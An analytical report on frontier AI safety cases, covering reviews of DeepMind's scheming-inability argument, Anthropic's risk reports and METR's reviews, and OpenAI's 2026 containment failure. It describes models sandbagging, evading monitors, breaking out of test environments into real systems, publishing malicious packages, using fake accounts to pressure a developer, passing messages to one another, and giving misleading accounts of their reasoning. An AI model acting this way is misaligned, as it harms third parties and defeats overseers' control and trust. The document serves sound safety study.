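The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They came from a university, a non-profit organisation and a volunteer taskforce on AI governance, and some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

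The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and, as Leveson recommends, set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They each read the paper alone first, to avoid swaying one another, and raised most of their main objections at this stage. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent much of their time constructing substitutes.

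The reviewers also had no power over the model, unlike ONR's specialists, who could keep a reactor shut until EDF answered their questions. The reviewers could only publish their questions, and by the time the review came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been on the market for a year and DeepMind had already released its successor.

### What was missing

The first gap was in the top claim, where Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and left it to society to set the threshold. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that society had not agreed on a threshold but thought DeepMind still had to say what its own safety case covered. They chose a working definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

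It was also unclear whether "the model" meant the trained network alone or the network with tools, memory and the software that runs it as an agent. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks and approve the results, and said that DeepMind had tested only the network itself. That is a little harsh, because in the situational awareness tests the model acted as an agent on a Linux computer with access to files. But most of the tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its situation over weeks of work.

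Phuong and colleagues described the setting just as vaguely. They did not say which teams would use the model, what it could change or who would check its work. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software used by billions of people.

Google DeepMind suggested that its safety case should also cover "immediate successors" within four months. That period was not tied to anything measurable, unlike the burn-up limits at Hunterston B. Customers want models that are better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, so the company's engineers were trying to improve both skills in the next models, and each improvement would weaken the safety case's argument.

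The hazard analysis was an informal description of the three kinds of sabotage. The paper had no hazard log, no ratings of severity or probability and no argument that the list was complete. The reviewers added other hazards, including mistakes by employees, who might give a model far more access than its task required. A model with that access could do serious damage without either of the two skills.

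The review lists 20 defeaters, or doubts about the argument. DeepMind had already noted half of them, including that a model might work too fast for people to supervise and that commercial pressure might lead a company to supervise it less. Phuong and colleagues still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the risk these doubts left or explain why it was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported.

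Google DeepMind's safety case gives no measure of confidence. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, while the diagram uses an unqualified "could not". The reviewers gave no figure either, because they saw little point in measuring confidence in an argument with so many unresolved defeaters.

### Do accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

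The reviewers' most striking objection was to C4, the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the analogy to employees. They offered two counterexamples to the claim.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases an ordinary change passed through ordinary controls without stealth.

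Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike does refute C4 as written. It also counts against the top claim if DeepMind meant that claim as broadly as it sounds. The reviewers read it that way because they assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

Most of the paper, however, is about deliberate sabotage, and accidents are much weaker evidence about that. Suppose a company's staff make a million routine changes and one honest mistake causes a disaster. Oversight missed that change, but it may still catch nearly all harmful ones, and a saboteur might need great stealth to succeed reliably. The accidents show that a single accepted change can cause severe harm without a long hidden campaign, but not how much stealth a deliberate version would need.

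A third example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, fits better. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008, far above the threshold, after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions from his managers. DeepMind could reply that the trader was one of the exceptionally skilled people its argument allows for. The paper does not define "top human-level stealth", so nobody could settle that disagreement.

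C7, on situational awareness, also had weak support. Phuong and colleagues cited two works as expert consensus that a model would need at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers agreed that these works treat it as important for deliberate deception, but found that neither establishes a minimum level. One of the works also describes failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model that learns to earn rewards in ways its trainers did not intend.

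### Moderate evidence and weak evidence

Even if C2 is true, the test results have to show that the model lacks one of the skills. To judge this, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They graded the answers in words:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the skill that matters | Moderate | Weak |
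| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the skill in real use | Weak | Weak |

The difference between the last two rows is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a model without the skill fails the tests 95% of the time. A model that could reliably do what the tests require might fail only 20% of the time, through bad luck or clumsy set-up. A reader who began undecided, at 50%, would then be

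0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

confident that the model could not do what the tests require. But a model with enough skill to cause trouble in real use might fail these particular tests 60% of the time, because it lacked the tools or memory it would have at work, or because it held back. Confidence that the model lacks that skill rises only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

The reviewers gave no such figures, because the inputs would be guesses and the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to realise that it must edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation well could also fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly.

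The outside reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests really informative, one about concealing traces and one about avoiding a monitor. A model might fail the customer support test because it plans poorly. Two others, including the one on decision sabotage, counted slightly against DeepMind's claim.

The two people who did this grading found that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but that the grades were not directly useful. That seems right, since the grades add little to the discovery that nine tests were close to being one test.

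### Three counter-cases

The team also wrote three counter-cases, in which it argued that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm. It did not argue that the model would cause such harm.

The first objection is to the tests. Its most serious point is that a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, since a model with the skills in question would have both the means and a reason to hide them. DeepMind had named this possibility but took no steps to rule it out. The tests also measure only behavior, so they cannot distinguish a model that fails to understand its situation from one that understands and chooses not to act. The reviewers add, much as Littlewood and Strigini did, that testing alone cannot establish a failure probability as low as about 1 in a billion. That target is among the strictest in engineering, but DeepMind had not shown even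 the 1 in 10,000 that ONR accepts for reactor software.

In the second counter-case, the reviewers challenge the reliance on human oversight. An AI system can produce more work than people can read, and the people checking that work get tired, hurry and come to trust a system that is usually right. Thousands of copies of one model can also share the same flaw. If a company also uses AI to write its monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the AI it oversees. These objections bear on C5 and C6, and DeepMind's own list of defeaters had covered part of them.

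The third is about the kind of evidence. The test scores are product evidence, which comes from examining the finished model. Process evidence concerns how the company builds, changes and supervises it. The reviewers identify four gaps that product evidence cannot fill:

- Results for one version may not apply after an update.
- The testing software may itself be faulty.
- The company may reduce its oversight under commercial pressure.
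- The people who design the tests may lack the necessary training.

CrowdStrike is a much better example here than in the dispute over stealth, because it shows how a careless update can make an established product dangerous. ONR's demand for "production excellence" rests on the same principle. Of the three counter-cases, this is the strongest argument against using the safety case to approve a deployment. It is also the least fair criticism of Phuong and colleagues, since nine researchers writing a paper could hardly vouch for Google's governance.

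### Research or a reason to release

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had intended it for one. The case is stronger as research, because DeepMind laid out its reasoning so that others could challenge individual steps, released the tests publicly, and published many of the objections itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues called it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. They considered METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the closest work to their own, and recommended that companies give outside reviewers more access and answer their objections over several rounds.

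They also recommended that any safety case supporting a release list the company as its author rather than named employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues. A company could do this and still name the person who accepts the risk, as the British military does.

By November 2025, Google DeepMind was applying the argument to Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". In its report on the model, DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind also described the approach as exploratory and said it had not set explicit criteria for accepting risk under it. It therefore used the inability claim to set aside a worrying result before deciding what level of risk was acceptable.

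Under the 2026 policy, DeepMind must assess a model that reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and the assessment may also consider the model's alignment and DeepMind's defences against the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly has sections on monitoring, alignment and the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risk.

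## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, periodically publishes a "risk report" in which it argues how large the severe risks from its most capable models are. While DeepMind's scheming case depended on the claim that its model lacked two skills, Anthropic also argues about what its models are trying to do and whether its safeguards would stop them. In August 2026 it rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do the damage.

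### From affirmative cases to risk reports

Anthropic came close to promising a safety case in earlier versions of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company would produce an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

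*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run for the company's later risk reports and assessed the models on sale that summer. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It gave three general reasons for rating the risk so low. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. The first reason soon stopped applying, because within a year Claude models were working alone for 10 to 34 hours in some cybersecurity tests.

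In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. That month, under a new version of the policy, it also published the first full *Risk Report* (2026), which covered several kinds of catastrophe. Risk reports appear periodically, whereas the affirmative case would have been due when a model crossed a threshold, so Anthropic can no longer put off the argument by deciding that no model has crossed it yet. But a periodic report mostly describes models that are already in use. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after that date.

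### Eight pathways to harm

The August report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which is slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic still needed an argument about the model because its own staff could use it.

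Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. It holds back effort across safety research in general.
2. It sabotages particular safety research.
3. It plants flaws in code that would help later misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the data used to train later models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates there.
6. It keeps running inside the company without authorisation.
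7. It undermines research at other AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Most of these cause harm later, through a future model or a mistaken research result, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic first separates misalignment that someone planted deliberately from misalignment that arose by accident in training. It then separates accidental harm through the eight pathways from accidental harm through any other route. The main part of the argument covers accidental harm through the eight pathways, and Anthropic divides it by what it knows about the misalignment and how widely the misalignment appears. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in most situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment affects it only in some.

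For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nobody intervened and by the chance that safeguards fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports these factors with numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody intervenes | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
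| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low in expectation (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7, that the threat analysis is sufficient, covers harm outside the eight pathways. The hospital pump's maker assumed its hazard list was complete. Anthropic argues that its own list is complete, but largely on the grounds that it looked for other important pathways and found none. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low, because planting it undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive.

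Part of Claim 5 depends on four steps. A model that tried to cause reversible harm would probably try more than once, some attempts would probably fall where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then probably limit the damage. If each step has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all four hold is about 66%, which is still "likely" but much less so than any single step. Irreversible harm needs a separate argument, because catching a later attempt would not undo harm already done.

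### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", does not appear in the table. A covert capability is the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and control a model. Most of the other claims rely on Claim 1, because Anthropic often argues that it would have noticed a problem if there were one, and has not. A clean record is good evidence only if the models cannot deceive their overseers.

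Claim 3 shows how much depends on this. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence against severe pervasive misalignment:

| Evidence | What Anthropic concludes from it |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments in training models to be misaligned | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that the current models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the current models' behaviour | Unlikely |

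Anthropic concludes from this evidence that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a weakness. The clean record of earlier models and the clean test results of current ones do share one, because both would be misleading if models could hide their aims.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that the chance of severe pervasive misalignment is 1% if Claim 1 is true. If Claim 1 is false, the clean record is uninformative and the chance is 20%. A reader who is 90% confident in Claim 1 should then put the overall chance at

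0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029,

or about 3%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the doubt about Claim 1. If confidence in Claim 1 rises to 99%, the total falls to about 1.2%. As with the pump, reducing the doubt helps more than improving the figure that holds when all is well.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. The limitations it lists in the section include that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. But Claim 1 is an inability claim, and such claims get harder to defend with every new model.

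Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well find errors that people missed, but its review is worth little as an independent check because the assessment is about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words rather than numbers. This avoids the false rigour that Goemans and colleagues warned of, but readers can't directly compare a rating of "low" with the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example, or with ONR's limits.

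A rating expressed in words can also stay the same when the risk rises. In an April 2026 update on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which left the rating unchanged. Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

By August the rating for misalignment had moved to "low". The models were more capable, and Anthropic was less sure of its evidence. In July it had learned that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, which made it less confident that training rarely produces severe misalignment by accident. It had also not yet reviewed the records of a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Yet Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The new rating therefore probably reflects lower confidence as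 much as a higher estimate of the danger, but readers can't tell from the rating how much each contributed.

The rating for automated research and development (R&D) has the same problem. It covers the risk that AI takes over so much research that power shifts dangerously or people lose control. According to ai.rud.is, the August rating was still "low", though with noticeably less conviction. But METR's review of the February report says Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low". Anthropic may have changed the word when it revised the February report. In August, Anthropic was concerned that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", so a better model would get much the same score.

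### What a rating commits Anthropic to

Anthropic's ratings do not require it to stop anything, unlike the burn-up limit at Hunterston B, which required a reactor to stop once it was reached. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the new policy is built on flexibility and the demand for a "strong argument". He concludes that its central principle is trust, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time.

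Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the new version dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken voluntarily, including delaying a Mythos model and filtering biological questions very aggressively. These steps are evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but outsiders cannot tell from them what it would do if its next report rated a risk "moderate".

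Between the two reports, Anthropic also updated the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. By August the research threshold referred to progress at twice the pace before AI assistance. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, although its own measure showed capabilities growing at an increasing rate.

Such a threshold is hard to apply, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Experience can justify changing a threshold by showing that the old one measured the wrong thing. But EDF needed ONR's agreement to its new crack limits, whereas Anthropic writes the threshold, decides when to revise it and judges whether a model has crossed it.

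### METR's reviews, 2025 to 2026

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR upheld Anthropic's conclusion in the pilot. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and Anthropic (2025) asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about a training method that might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to accept many answers without verifying them, and it warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

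In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version, along with other non-public evidence. Although it found several of the supporting claims weak, it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had already been in use for weeks without a major incident.

That kind of evidence exists only after release, and it was less complete than it looked. In January, an early version of the same model broke into other organisations' systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The break-in does not contradict METR's statement, because it happened during testing, not ordinary use. But it shows that the absence of known incidents was weak evidence when nobody had searched for them.

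METR (2026) was less satisfied with the February report's section on automated R&D, saying in May that it did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR had seen additional non-public material and kept to that judgment in an updated review. An argument can fail even if its conclusion is true, so this judgment did not mean METR thought the risk was high.

From September METR published three more assessments, each on different terms:

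| METR's assessment in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| 20 October, misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Could veto publication or redact any part |
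| 5 November, automated R&D section of the August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

The September summary appeared in Anthropic's own document on the model. METR (2026) noted that it had worked under an unpaid agreement. Working without a fee removes one source of pressure, but METR still depended on Anthropic for access to the model and most of the evidence.

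The most serious criticism is in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

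This agreement depends on the models' capabilities still being limited. The "low" rating may be correct, but it will not stay correct as Anthropic improves the models. The methods matter more than the rating, because Anthropic would need them to notice when the risk was no longer low.

Anthropic could have blocked this review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. However, they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

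### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

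These terms address two weaknesses of the earlier reviews. Evaluators inside the company can look for evidence themselves, instead of judging what Anthropic chose to put in a report, and Anthropic cannot suppress a conclusion it dislikes. The October review began before the announcement and was done without this access.

METR issued its first report from a high-access assessment on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had judged that they had not. Neither could settle the question with a test score because the tests had stopped registering improvement.

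Anthropic kept control of the evidence and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one.

METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts cannot check whether METR chose the right one. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had found that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

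METR also has no power to keep a model out of use. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it can break into practice systems, without the usual safeguards against hacking, to see its full ability. In one set of tests, built by an outside partner, Anthropic relied on the environment having no internet connection and told the models it had none. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the environment was online after a misunderstanding between the company and its partner.

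Anthropic checked only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July 2026. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had broken into real systems at three organisations. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, the one from January.

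| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |

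Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search method. A method that missed half of all incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. By the formula used for Sizewell B's software, finding all four shows with 95% confidence only that the method misses no more than about 53% of incidents. The method's designers also knew about the four incidents beforehand. The main reason for confidence is therefore how widely Anthropic searched.

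### The first explanation did not hold

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. It also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later walked back the letter.

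In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew the earlier account after finding two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 test from points partway through, editing what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

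The milder reading is defensible because all the models kept to the exercise they had been given, none tried to hide what it had done, and Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened in an offline environment. But taking the environment offline would only have hidden the problem. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe because it had never run an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

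The change of account also weakens the August argument, because Claim 1 depends on Anthropic being able to tell what its models are doing and why. In July, Anthropic accepted a model's own explanation of an attack on real systems, and it needed more than a month of experiments to conclude that the explanation was biased. The incident shows that a model's stated reasoning can mislead even people with good reason to read it carefully. It does not show a strong covert capability, since Mythos 5 did not conceal its actions.

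Claim 2, that known misalignment does little harm, also needs revision. Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be. The results for Claim 5 were mixed. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour, but new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

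### What Anthropic changed in practice

Anthropic isolated its test environments more securely, extended its monitoring and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It added tests modelled on the incidents and began removing training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

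Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time that was true, so Anthropic was cautious about what the results showed.

The UK institute's separate incident raises the same difficulty. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why later models behaved better. Training may have improved them, as Anthropic thinks, or they may recognise tests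 more often, which would not make them safer in real use.

As with the test environment, Anthropic wrongly believed that its filters against biological weapons were in place. These filters, which are meant to stop its models helping anyone make such weapons, did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote its February report during this gap without knowing about it, and later raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons.

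Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, and the gap is not evidence that anyone misused the models. But someone could have caught both errors by checking whether a network was disconnected and whether a filter was on. A safety case for a reactor or a pump would need evidence on both points, like the log showing that every hospital pump had received its new software.

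### The delay to training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

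Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic can decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

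## OpenAI in 2026: a containment failure and draft rules for safety cases

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then slowed its training, and on 28 September it published draft guidelines for safety cases about training. DeepMind and Anthropic had mostly written safety arguments for models they had already built, but OpenAI now wants a written argument before a training run starts or continues.

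### The July break-in and the pauses

The break-in happened during an internal test of hacking ability. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the main model involved was a research model about as large as OpenAI's existing GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI began its security response the next day and later called the incident a "warning shot".

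OpenAI had monitors that look for dangerous behaviour, but it was not running them on this model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own research.

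On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model's ability as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the definition.

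OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer and autumn. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a model built for long tasks, before 20 July | Failures that its tests had missed | Wrote new tests, added monitoring and limited access |
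| Research work in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools, July | The break-in | Checked each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The break-in | Strengthened isolation and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's abilities | Introduced new safety and security requirements |
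| Training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet again | Added blocks in two independent layers |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August announcement. In her view, slowing down should mean taking however long it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard. This approach requires someone to define that standard.

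### What had failed in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's standard was its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety policy first published in 2023 and revised in 2025. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical", and a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards, but company leaders can reject its advice.

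OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case chose a financial threshold of $1 billion, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. The July break-in disproved some assumptions behind a claim that severe harm was unlikely, and OpenAI had not set out those assumptions in a safety case. The claim itself was not disproved, because nothing OpenAI has reported about the break-in comes close to its definition of severe harm.

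The most important assumption was that OpenAI could judge a model's abilities well enough to decide how closely to watch it. Under a policy based on levels of ability, a model that the company rates too low gets too few safeguards. OpenAI had not seen the risk in July, and its new rules still depend on this judgement. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters in August that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

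OpenAI had also relied on isolation to contain its models and on pre-deployment tests to reveal bad behaviour. The break-in showed that the isolation could fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the model built for long tasks failed in ways the tests had not captured. A check just before release would also not have covered a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

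One part of the policy worked, since OpenAI's evaluations flagged Astra before its release and the company tightened its controls without waiting for proof that the model had reached the critical level. Even so, it announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework.

### The evidence for resuming

On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to gather more evidence of alignment before it started its largest run. It started the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the new requirements were in place, but gives no argument that they were sufficient for that run.

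It gave more evidence for Astra's release:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking requests that use tricks to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into nearby security systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | No attempts |

The improvement in refusals is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

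1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59.

For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. The announcement included no estimate for all the defences together.

OpenAI did not state how many times it ran the break-in test on Astra. By the formula used for Sizewell B's software, 100 tests without a break-in attempt would rule out only attempt rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also based the test on the July incident, so the test mainly shows that Astra does not repeat a known failure.

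OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that about a month later the company shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. The company's tests could therefore stop a launch.

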